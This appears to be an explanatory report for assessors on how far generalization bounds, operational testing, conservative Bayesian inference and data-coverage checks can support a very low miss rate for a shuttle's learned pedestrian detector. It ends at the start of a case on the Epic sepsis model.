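Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks in 2017. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) describes their method as a search for the distribution Q that made the PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. Their network had three layers and classified MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Göring and colleagues put the bound on the error rate at about 17%, for a network that got about 2.5% of test digits wrong. This was a theoretical advance because it showed that a network with far more weights than training examples could have a meaningful guarantee. However, the bound applied to a network with random noise in its weights, and a developer would normally install one without noise.

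Research since then has lowered the bounds and extended them to networks people might actually use. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reduced the bound for noisy networks on MNIST to about 2.3% in 2021, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published bounds for heavily compressed networks in 2022. The 2026 bounds in the table hold with 95% or 99% confidence. The older figures come from the comparison by Göring and colleagues, who rounded some of them.

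| Images | Work | What the bound covers | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dziugaite and Roy, 2017 | Network with noisy weights | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2021 | Network with noisy weights | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified network | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | Compressed network | not listed | about 58% |
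| CIFAR-10 | Bazinet and colleagues | Unmodified network | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | Unmodified network | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | Simple rule on a pretrained network's features | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Göring and colleagues | Unmodified network | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | Göring and colleagues | Simple rule on a pretrained network's features | 20.9% | 23.1% |

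Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the unmodified network by using a surrogate, a second model for which a good bound is available. The network can be wrong only where the surrogate is also wrong or where the two disagree, so its error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement. Measuring disagreement takes no labels, which would suit a shuttle operator with plenty of unlabelled video. However, allowing for disagreement loosens the bound, which rises from 14.0% to 28.1% with the noisy CIFAR-10 networks as surrogate. Their best results, shown in the table, use a surrogate trained on a random subset of the examples and tested on the rest.

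Göring and colleagues divide the training images into five parts and train a network on four. They then give each image in the fifth part the majority label among the training images that the network represents most similarly. Their bound on the error rate of a network trained on all the images is the sum of three rates, each with a margin for chance: how often this labelling rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the first network, and how often the two networks disagree. They place their proof in the tradition of held-out testing and call the mathematics intentionally elementary. When they use a pretrained network's features, the rule itself is the classifier, and the bound is valid only if the pretraining did not use the images in question.

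They also report bounds on ImageNet-V2, a later collection of similar photographs, and present this as an extension to distribution shift. The result is weaker than it sounds, because they computed a new guarantee from labelled ImageNet-V2 images and did not carry over the one for the original ImageNet. A shuttle developer who moved to another campus would likewise have to collect and label new encounters.

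Specialists also disagree about what counts as a successful bound. Than and Phan present their bounds as non-vacuous for unmodified networks. When Bazinet and colleagues recomputed a bound of this type on their own networks, they got error bounds of 86.6% for MNIST and 90.6% for CIFAR-10. Each dataset has ten classes, so random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

Generalization bounds are less developed for language models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) credits Lotfi and colleagues with the first non-vacuous ones, which required extreme compression of the models.

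Those bounds treated whole documents as the examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* builds on a later method that uses tokens, the pieces of words that a model predicts one at a time. Than and Phan object that bounds of this kind may not hold for the original model. One such bound, for example, covers a version of LLaMA 2 with its weights stored at two bits each. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, a bound of 14.84 bits, against 15.62 for random guessing. This guarantees that the model predicts at least as well as random guessing among about 29,000 tokens instead of 50,000.

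The lowest bound in the table, 1.4%, is still 140 times the shuttle's target, and it concerns small photographs that each show one object.

### What the European aviation projects concluded

EASA has studied whether such bounds could serve as certification evidence. It ran two Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. EASA's 2020 report on the first project covers generalisation and how its guarantees might fit into a safety assessment, alongside in-flight monitoring and filtering of the network's outputs.

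*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) attaches conditions to these guarantees. Developers must carefully control how they evaluate several models on the same test data, or they may invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee must also still hold when the model moves from the development computers to the onboard hardware. The inputs in service must fit the distribution that the developers identified from the requirements, which CoDANN II calls "an essential prerequisite" for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. CoDANN II therefore treats the guarantee as one part of a safety assessment, dependent on other components to detect unfamiliar inputs.

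The other project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), tested bounds on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project for EASA. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP Final Report* that some bounds are precise for moderately sized networks and increase confidence that behaviour on the test data will persist. The results for deep networks were inconclusive. The goals, which included a 10% word error rate for the speech task and 95% accuracy for damage detection, were also much less demanding than the shuttle's.

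The MLEAP Consortium's full report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists misunderstood bounds among the common pitfalls, because some norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation. A norm-based measure is calculated from the size of the weights, and a larger value is supposed to indicate a greater risk of poor generalisation. When the correlation is negative, networks with larger values tend to generalise better, so an assessor who used the measure to choose between two detectors would tend to pick the worse one. Norm-based bounds can also be too large to be useful. Bazinet and colleagues calculated a bound of about 4 × 10²¹ percent for a CIFAR-10 network that was wrong on 5.8% of test images. They attribute the size of the bound to the usual training objective, which drives the weights up.

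Galibert and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors, because every bound rests on assumptions about the quality of the data. These are the consortium's opinions and do not commit EASA to accepting or rejecting a bound in an application.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

Even a tight bound would not cover a network's behaviour outside the distribution it was trained on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. The model the developer gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random initial weights.

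A simple example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and how long people stay infectious. Early case counts determine only the growth rate of infections, and many pairs of values produce the same growth rate. Two models can therefore fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. More data from the same early weeks would not show which model is right.

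To look for the same effect in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks of one type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then tested all 50 on altered copies of those images. On heavily pixelated copies, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would typically differ by about ten points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which networks would be more accurate on the altered ones.

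The fall in accuracy from 76% to 20% on pixelated images affected all 50 networks and is a much larger problem than the differences between them. The differences still matter to an assessor because they show that an ordinary test cannot distinguish networks that will behave differently in changed conditions. Choosing the network with the best test score therefore does not select for robustness. Larger networks with more pretraining did better on the pixelated images, at 55.5%, but their results still varied between seeds. The same group found a similar effect in ten networks that detect diabetic eye disease. Performance varied more between these networks on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

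The shuttle's developer could repeat the experiment by training ten detectors with different random seeds and comparing them at dusk, with drops on the lens, and with partly hidden pedestrians. If the detectors varied widely in one of these conditions, that would mean the training data had not determined how the detector behaves there, and the assessor should ask for direct evidence on the version that will be installed. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all ten could share the same fault.

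### What an assessor may infer from a bound

Suppose the shuttle's safety case includes the PAC-Bayes result of 4.9%. If the assumptions hold, the assessor may conclude that the detector has learned something about pedestrians rather than only memorising the recordings, but the result does not support a claim of 1 in 10,000. It limits only the average miss rate over all encounters, not the rate for people behind parked vans. The 95% is how often the method gives a valid limit across repeated samples, not the probability that this particular detector is safe.

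An assessor can check several conditions from the developer's records. The bound should apply to the network installed on the shuttle's computer, not to a version with extra noise or compression. It should count missed encounters, and n should be the number of independent encounters. The prior must not depend on the examples used in the bound. If the developer tried 20 priors and reported the best result, the calculation should divide δ by 20, which adds about 3 to the numerator. This hardly changes a bound with a KL of 5,000, but a bound reported to reach the shuttle's target with 100,000 encounters would then miss it by a wide margin.

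The first assumption to question is that future encounters will come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Records of past encounters cannot confirm this, and a small departure from it is enough to defeat a claim as strict as the shuttle's. If a share s of next year's encounters is of a kind missing from the recordings, the overall miss rate can rise by as much as s. A detector that missed all of these encounters but no others would meet the target only if they made up no more than 1 in 10,000 of the total, or one every two years.

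A building site could easily exceed that. Suppose its workers carry boards onto the road for one week, producing 100 encounters, and the detector misses 1 in 20 of them. It would then miss five people that year, ten times the claimed rate, even though the theorem and the calculation were both correct. An assessor who receives a bound should therefore ask where, when and with which camera the developer recorded the encounters before checking the algebra.

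## How much testing supports how small a failure rate

Testing the finished detector on new encounters gets much closer to the shuttle's target than these bounds do, because training can no longer select a network that happens to suit the examples. About 30,000 new encounters without a miss would support the claim of 1 in 10,000, compared with the 50 million in the PAC-Bayes example. One shuttle would still need six years of driving to meet that many, and the 30,000 figure holds only under conditions that are easy to violate.

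### The number of tests for a given rate

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the person in one encounter. If encounters are independent, the probability of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Assessors commonly ask for a test that a detector with miss rate p would pass by luck only 5% of the time, and they call this 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for n gives

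n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/10,000, this is −2.9957 / −0.000100005, which rounds up to 29,956 encounters. When p is small, the answer is close to 3/p, which is useful for a quick check.

One miss doesn't have to end the test, but it makes the test longer. A detector with rate p can now pass by luck with no misses or with exactly one, and the two probabilities together must not exceed 5%:

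(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

The shuttle needs about 47,400 encounters if one miss is allowed, and about 63,000 if two are. The developer should fix the permitted number of misses before the test starts, because extending the test only after seeing a miss gives the component a second chance to pass by luck.

| Miss rate to support | Encounters, no misses | Encounters, one miss | Driving time for one shuttle, no misses |
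|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 7 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 6 years |
| 7.5 in 1 million | about 399,400 | about 632,500 | 80 years |

The last row is the rate that the EU's indicative limit would require of the shuttle's detector if 1 collision in 50 is fatal.

As with the bounds, the 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, because that probability also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction.

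The test can also fail a detector that meets the claim. A detector that misses 1 in 30,000 encounters, a third of the claimed rate, has only a 37% chance of completing 29,956 encounters without a miss. To pass 95% of the time, a detector would need a miss rate of about 1 in 584,000. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the claim is false.

A test with no failures supports a much weaker claim about any particular group of pedestrians. If one shuttle encounters 100 people a year stepping out from behind parked vans, they would account for about 600 of the 29,956 encounters in the test, which is only enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 200. The shuttle would need 300 years to support a rate of 1 in 10,000 for this group alone.

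### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

For failures per hour, the same reasoning gives t = −ln(0.05)/λ, where λ is the failure rate and t is the number of failure-free hours required. The airliner target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 3 billion hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, contains the classic version of this calculation. For a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets would rarely cover more than ten copies.

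One possible shortcut is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the record of bugs that programmers have found and fixed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

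The other shortcut is to run tests faster than real time, which helps systems that receive few inputs. At a tenth of a second per test, a system with one input a day needs 1.3 years of testing for the same target, but one with ten inputs a second, such as a flight controller, gains nothing. The shuttle is more like the slow system, since a computer could replay 30,000 recorded encounters within days. But somebody still has to record 30,000 different encounters and decide whether the detector was right in each one. Butler and Finelli warn that judging an output often takes longer than producing it.

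Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year by calculating how likely a system that has not yet failed is to keep working. In a simple version of the calculation, the assessor first treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without a failure, the probability that the next m also succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). When m = n, this is just over one half. After six years without a miss, the shuttle's assessor could give only about even odds on another six. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this rule to the airliner target and get about 115,000 years of testing.

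### What the formula assumes

A trained detector normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same images, so the randomness in its failures comes from which encounters the shuttle meets. The formula therefore requires test encounters that are a random sample from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of encounter occurs in real use.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) works through an example with a stop-sign detector for German roads. The target is to miss at most 0.2% of signs, with 99.99% confidence. The detector may miss at most 148 of 100,000 test images, rather than 200, to allow for a lucky test result. This assumes that the images represent German public roads. If 1 use in 2,000 falls outside the conditions that the test represents, such as a trip across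 the French border, Kläs and colleagues count every such use as a miss. The permitted rate in the test then drops to about 0.15%. AMLAS recommends over-representing difficult cases in the test set, but results from such a set must be reweighted to match real use before they can go into the formula.

The tests must also be independent, so n should count encounters, not video frames. Suppose a test report lists 30,000 frames with a pedestrian and no misses, but the frames come from 300 encounters. Using n = 30,000 appears to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but the correct n is 300. Solving (1 − p)^300 = 0.05 gives p = 0.0099, or about 1 miss in 100 encounters. A detector with that rate would miss about 50 people a year.

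Misses can also cluster across whole encounters. For example, low sun might blind the camera to everyone on one stretch of road for half an hour. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this by adding a second unknown, the probability r that the system fails again immediately after a failure. If r is 0.9, misses come in runs of ten on average. For the same overall miss rate, runs then begin a tenth as often as single misses would, so a test is much more likely to finish before one begins. The shuttle would therefore need about 300,000 encounters without a miss, instead of 30,000.

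Salako and Zhao also found that a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a clean one. This is because a system with rare, long runs of failures would usually produce a clean record too. A few isolated failures among many successes are evidence against such runs.

The model must also stay unchanged during the test, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets the same condition for reliability claims. If the developer retrains the detector after 20,000 encounters, only the remaining 9,956 test the new version, and they support a failure rate of about 1 in 3,300.

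Finally, somebody has to judge correctly whether the detector reported each person in time. If reviewers overlook half of the misses, the required number of encounters without a recorded miss doubles to about 59,900. A worse mistake is to take the list of encounters from the detector's own log. A person the detector never reported doesn't appear there, so the count of complete misses will be zero however bad the detector is. The developer needs another source for the list, such as a laser scanner or people who watch the raw video.

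### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Assessors accept aircraft software by combining test results with prior reasons to expect no faults. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced Conservative Bayesian Inference (CBI), which quantifies this reasoning. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

Let θ be the assessor's probability, before testing, that the system has no faults that could cause a dangerous failure. With probability 1 − θ it has such faults and fails dangerously with some unknown probability q per demand. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a probability for every possible value of q, which nobody can justify. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the most pessimistic prediction always comes from putting the whole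 of 1 − θ on a single value of q, so the assessor only has to find the worst value.

By Bayes' theorem, after n demands without a failure, the probability that the next m also pass without one is

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^(n+m)) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)^n)

Now let m = 10n and write x for (1 − q)^n, the probability that a faulty system gets through the n tests. Subtracting the expression from 1 gives the probability F of at least one failure in the next 10n demands:

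F = (1 − θ)(x − x^11) / (θ + (1 − θ)x)

The worst case is an intermediate value of x. When x is close to 0, the tests would almost certainly have exposed the faults, and when x is close to 1, the faults cause failures so rarely that they will probably stay hidden in future too.

- For θ = 0.95, F is largest at x ≈ 0.78, where x^11 ≈ 0.065. Then F = 0.05 × 0.715 / 0.989, which is about 3.6%.
- For θ = 0.5, the halves cancel and F = (x − x^11)/(1 + x). This is largest at x ≈ 0.747, where F = 0.707/1.747, or about 40%.

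With θ = 0.95, the worst fault is one that causes a failure about once in 4n demands. It had a 78% chance of escaping the tests and has over a 90% chance of causing a failure during the next 10n demands. The same calculation gives these upper limits on the probability of a failure for other values of θ:

| θ before testing | Failure in the next n demands | Failure in the next 10n demands |
|---|---|---|
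| 0.95 | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 84% |
| 0 | up to 100% | up to 100% |

Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the top row when they write that, after n hours without a failure, an assessor with 95% confidence in traditional assurance can expect another 10n failure-free hours.

A prior that looks pessimistic can make the assessor too optimistic after testing. Suppose the assessor assumes that the system, if faulty, fails on nearly every demand. A single success then almost proves that the system is fault-free. Strigini and Povyakalo give the same warning about treating all values of q, the probability that a faulty system fails on a demand, as equally likely. The value of q that gives the most pessimistic prediction depends on how many tests the system has passed and on what the assessor wants to predict, so no single value is right for every case.

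The initial θ represents the assessor's trust in the rest of the assurance argument and does not come from testing. For the shuttle's door controller, that trust could rest on the complete check of its code. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two other sources: the record of earlier products from the same development process, and the known share of faults that the verification methods catch. They admit that few organisations have collected such data, and that nobody can be certain an earlier product was fault-free, however long it ran without trouble.

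A single failure removes the basis for this trust, because it reduces the probability that the system is fault-free to zero. The worst case for q is then a system that fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength of the method, because engineers abandon the old argument and start again when a product thought to be fault-free fails.

### Does a neural network qualify?

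Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) intended the idea of a probability of perfection for systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect". A pedestrian detector is not such a system, and its developer usually knows from the test record that it makes errors, as SMIRK's detector did on 191 internal test images. A detector can miss one image without missing the whole encounter, but nothing in the network prevents it from missing several in a row. An assessor therefore cannot justify a θ above zero for such a detector. The bottom row of the table then applies, and a failure-free test of any length does not change the worst-case prediction.

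Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly doubt that systems with learned components are eligible for CBI, since the methods that would justify a high θ don't work on them. The best reply comes from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, whose version does not require anyone to believe in perfection. The assessor instead gives probability θ to the failure rate being no higher than some engineering goal g, which is stricter than the claimed rate p. In the worst case for a clean test, a system that meets the goal fails at exactly the rate g, and any other system fails at a rate just above p, where it is hardest to expose. To make the claim 95% probable, the developer needs

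n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / ln((1 − g)/(1 − p))

clean tests, where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues apply this to a driverless car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. If the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough. An assessor with only 10% confidence would need 476 million.

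For the shuttle, suppose the goal is at most 1 miss in 100,000 encounters. With θ = 0.9 the developer needs about 8,300 clean encounters, which take less than two years of driving. With θ = 0.5 it needs about 32,700, slightly more than the classical 29,956, and with θ = 0.1 about 57,100. If the assessor also assumes that no detector could have a miss rate below 1 in a million, a single miss again raises the requirement sharply, from about 8,300 to about 54,000 for θ = 0.9. No amount of testing can support a rate below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

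The mathematics of this reply is sound, but it doesn't show where the 90% should come from. An assessor who is 90% sure of 1 in 100,000 already believes something stricter than the claim, and demonstrating that stricter rate by classical testing would take 300,000 encounters. The assessor can count earlier test results towards θ or n, but not both. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing much of this confidence on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning and can stop the vehicle. Those subsystems would be a good reason to trust the shuttle, but they provide little evidence about the detector alone. For the detector, θ would have to rest mainly on the argument from training data to real use, which nobody has proved.

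### Warning signs in a test report

Reuse of a test set is probably the easiest problem to overlook. The 5% chance of a lucky pass applies to one detector that the developer tests once. If the developer tests ten versions, each with a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, assuming independent results. Dividing the 5% by ten corrects for this and raises the requirement from 29,956 to about 53,000 encounters. The correction works only if the developer chose the ten versions before seeing any results. Once somebody adjusts the training to fix misses found in the test, the test set has become training data, and the developer needs a new one. The assessor should ask for a log of every run on the test set, including failed runs.

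After a detector misses someone, the developer may retrain it and restart the test count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) draws on a 1997 result by Littlewood and David Wright to argue for keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix changed nothing. In one of its examples, a program needs 4,602 demands without a failure, or 9,229 in total if it fails once. If it fails on demand 1,000 and the count restarts, it can pass after 5,602 in total. The paper's worst-case method requires far more testing, about 46,900 demands without a failure or 52,300 with one, under one set of prior beliefs. Under some weaker beliefs, no number of later successes can make up for a failure. For a neural network, even assuming that the fix changed nothing may be too optimistic, because retraining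 can make the detector worse at encounters it used to handle.

Simulated tests become a problem when a report counts them together with real ones. A simulator can quickly produce 29,000 encounters, but only of the kinds its programmers thought to include. If a report combines these with 1,000 real encounters and finds no misses, only the real ones support a claim about the detector's miss rate in real use, and they support a rate of about 1 in 334. The simulated encounters show how the detector performs in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues would let failure-free simulation raise the assessor's prior confidence θ, which seems the right way to use it. The developer then has to argue that the simulator reproduces the circumstances in which the real detector fails.

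## Judging whether the data cover the conditions of use

A failure-free test supports a claim only about the conditions in which the developer tested. Some real encounters will happen in other conditions, so the shuttle's total miss rate is a weighted average:

total miss rate = (1 − u) × p + u × q

where

- u is the share of real encounters that happen in conditions absent from the tests;
- p is the miss rate in the tested conditions;
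- q is the miss rate in the untested conditions, which nobody has measured.

Testing can show that p is low. For the step that remains unproved with a learned component, the assessor has to judge coverage by deciding whether u is small enough for the claim to hold even if q is poor.

Suppose the shuttle's developer completes 59,914 encounters without a miss, about twice the number needed when the tests cover everything. This supports a p of 1 in 20,000, which uses up half of the permitted 1 in 10,000. If u is 0.1%, q can be at most (0.0001 − 0.999 × 0.00005) / 0.001, or about 5%. Other values of u give these limits:

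| Share of use in untested conditions (u) | Such encounters per year | Highest permitted miss rate there (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 1 every four years | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 5% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 500 | 0.055% |

More testing in the same conditions would help very little. Even if p were zero, q would still have to be below 1% if u were 1%. The developer gains more by testing in new conditions, which reduces u, or by adding a guard that stops the shuttle when an input looks unfamiliar, which reduces q.

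### Estimating the untested share

Nobody can calculate u from the test results, because the tests contain no examples of what they leave out. The assessor needs a separate record of real use. Suppose people watch raw video of the campus roads for a year and sort the 5,000 encounters into kinds, such as "child, partly hidden, wet road". Some kinds will be missing from the test set, and the developer can add tests for them. Other kinds will be missing from the video too, because they did not occur that year.

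In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate this remainder and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of encounters. If 20 kinds occurred exactly once in 5,000 encounters, u is about 0.4%, and q must be below about 1.25%.

The estimate of u depends on how finely people sort the encounters. If they split "wet road" into "damp" and "puddles", more kinds will occur only once and the estimate will rise. Ideally the detector's miss rate would be about the same throughout each kind, but nobody knows in advance which kinds meet that condition. The estimate also assumes that next year's traffic will resemble the traffic in the survey, and it cannot reflect features that nobody recorded, such as whether people were carrying umbrellas. A high estimate is therefore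 a good reason to reject a claim, but a low one is much weaker evidence for it.

### Listing the factors and checking the data against them

Engineers divide coverage into two properties. Data are complete if they contain every kind of condition in the operating domain, and representative if those conditions occur in about the same proportions as in real use. Incomplete data increase u, and unrepresentative data make the measured p wrong.

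Checking either property starts with a list of the factors that could affect the detector. Some, such as light and rain, come from the operating domain. Galibert and colleagues, in their work for EASA, list several levels at which an image can change: its pixels, the domain, an object, the scene or the scenario. For the shuttle, respective examples might be a dirty lens, winter light, a new type of wheelchair, a crowd outside a lecture hall, and a person who turns back halfway across the road. A list that covers only weather and time of day would leave out most of these.

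Each factor then becomes a requirement that somebody can check. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, gives an example in which a component reads hospital scans and UK hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, so the developer has to gather data from all four. Another example requires enough images of people pushing bicycles, because they had caused failures in the past. The engineers learned about that factor from a failure, so an assessor should ask for incident records from similar products as well as the developer's own list.

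The next check is to compare the data with the record of real use. Suppose 4% of campus encounters happen in low sun on a wet road, but only 0.5% of the test encounters do. If the detector misses 1 in 1,000 people in that condition and 1 in 50,000 elsewhere, its average miss rate is about 1 in 40,000 on the test set but would be about 1 in 17,000 on the campus. The data are complete in this respect, and the developer can correct the average by reweighting, but only because somebody measured how often the condition occurs on the campus.

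Conditions that are harmless separately may cause a miss together, so the developer also has to test combinations. Suppose the list has seven factors: light (three values), road surface (two), type of person (five), movement (three), whether something partly hides the person (two), clothing (three) and stretch of road (four). These produce 2,160 combinations but only 204 pairs of values, and a few dozen well-chosen encounters can include every pair at least once. Software testers often settle for pairs because many faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. That assumption is less safe for a neural network. Testing each pair once reveals combinations that the detector cannot handle at all, but one success per pair is very weak evidence about the miss rate.

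### What the MLEAP project found about coverage tools

Software can do some of this checking. In the MLEAP project, Galibert and colleagues looked for tools that could assess whether a dataset is complete and representative. They identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties, including the development process, other aspects of data quality and the requirements that shape the operating domain. They reviewed more than 80 references, chose the methods that seemed applicable, and tried them on small practice datasets, then larger familiar ones, and finally the project's aviation tasks.

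None of the tools isolated even a subset of the factors, though ideally they would have isolated each one. Most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly, so their output was vague and experts had to analyse it rigorously. The researchers obtained results for images and for the tables of numbers in the collision-avoidance task, but nothing helpful for speech. They still found the results encouraging overall and dismissed few of the methods, although no tool was sufficient by itself. They recommend using the operating domain to specify what data to collect, and then using the trained model's behaviour to find gaps in the data.

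According to EASA's published slides on the project, developers often leave completeness and representativeness unaddressed, and few tools exist to address them. If the shuttle's developer reports "98% coverage", the assessor should ask who wrote the list of conditions behind that percentage. A person has to judge whether the list is good enough, because the tool can only measure how much of it the data cover.

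### Estimating performance by situation

Even complete data can hide a weak subgroup in a good average. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate estimate for each situation, meaning each combination of conditions such as "foggy, dawn or dusk". For a situation with r successes and s failures, their default settings give

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

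With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. As data accumulate, the uncertainty falls towards zero. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides the evidence among the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that it was raining during a failure, the system counts 0.8 of a failure under rain and 0.2 under dry conditions. The overall estimate is the average across situations, weighted by how often each occurs.

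Herd and colleagues first checked the method in a simulation with eight situations whose failure rates they had set themselves. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had moved close to the true rates, with wider margins for rare situations. They then applied it to a modern object detector, YOLOv12, using 10,000 labelled road images. The results for people were:

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
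|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled figure does not show the problem in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the separate estimates into an overall one, the detection rate was the same 65.3%, but the uncertainty was about 21 times higher than in the pooled calculation. The higher value includes uncertainty about rare situations and how often they occur.

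The 22 people in fog are very little evidence. Under the method's assumptions, the true detection rate in fog could plausibly be from about 10% to 44%. Several of the 22 may have appeared in the same image, which would make the uncertainty larger. Herd and colleagues would either restrict use in such conditions or collect more data in them first.

The researchers also acknowledge the method's limits. It counts a missed person in the distance the same as one directly ahead, and it assumes a constant failure rate within each situation. If people label the situations wrongly, the estimates for difficult conditions become too optimistic. In one test, the researchers deliberately assigned evidence from clear days to foggy dawns, which raised the estimate for fog. The overall figure also assumes that the list of situations is complete, so it cannot account for conditions that nobody has met or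 thought of. CUBICS therefore helps an assessor estimate p for each situation, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about u.

Distinguishing many situations also raises the shuttle's estimated miss rate. If the developer spread 59,914 failure-free encounters evenly over the 2,160 combinations, each would receive about 28. The formula would then give an estimated miss rate of about 1 in 30 for every situation, and so for the shuttle overall. With these default settings, the overall estimate would exceed 1 in 10,000 if the developer distinguished more than five equally common situations. A more favourable starting assumption would allow more situations, but the developer would have to justify it.

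### Subgroups that nobody labelled

CUBICS can find a weakness only in categories that somebody has defined. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night as a condition that their categories would miss. To find such conditions, the assessor can look through the failures for something they have in common.

A good detector leaves few failures to examine, so it makes sense to look also at detections that only just met the requirement. The claim requires the detector to report a person by the time the shuttle is 10 metres away. If it usually reports people at 25 metres but reports people in dark coats at 12, dark coats are a weakness even if the test contains no misses. However, some groups will look weak by chance. A statistical check with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about five of every 100 groups that are no worse than average, so the developer should test any suspected group again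 on new encounters.

A test at a site the developer did not choose can expose factors that nobody listed. Suppose the assessor picks a second campus with the same light, weather, road surfaces and mix of people as the first. If the detector misses many more people there, the list omits something important. A good result is reassuring, though both campuses may lack some of the same conditions. Hospitals have run this kind of check on a widely used medical model, and their results differed greatly from the developer's.

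### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Epic had developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

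The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

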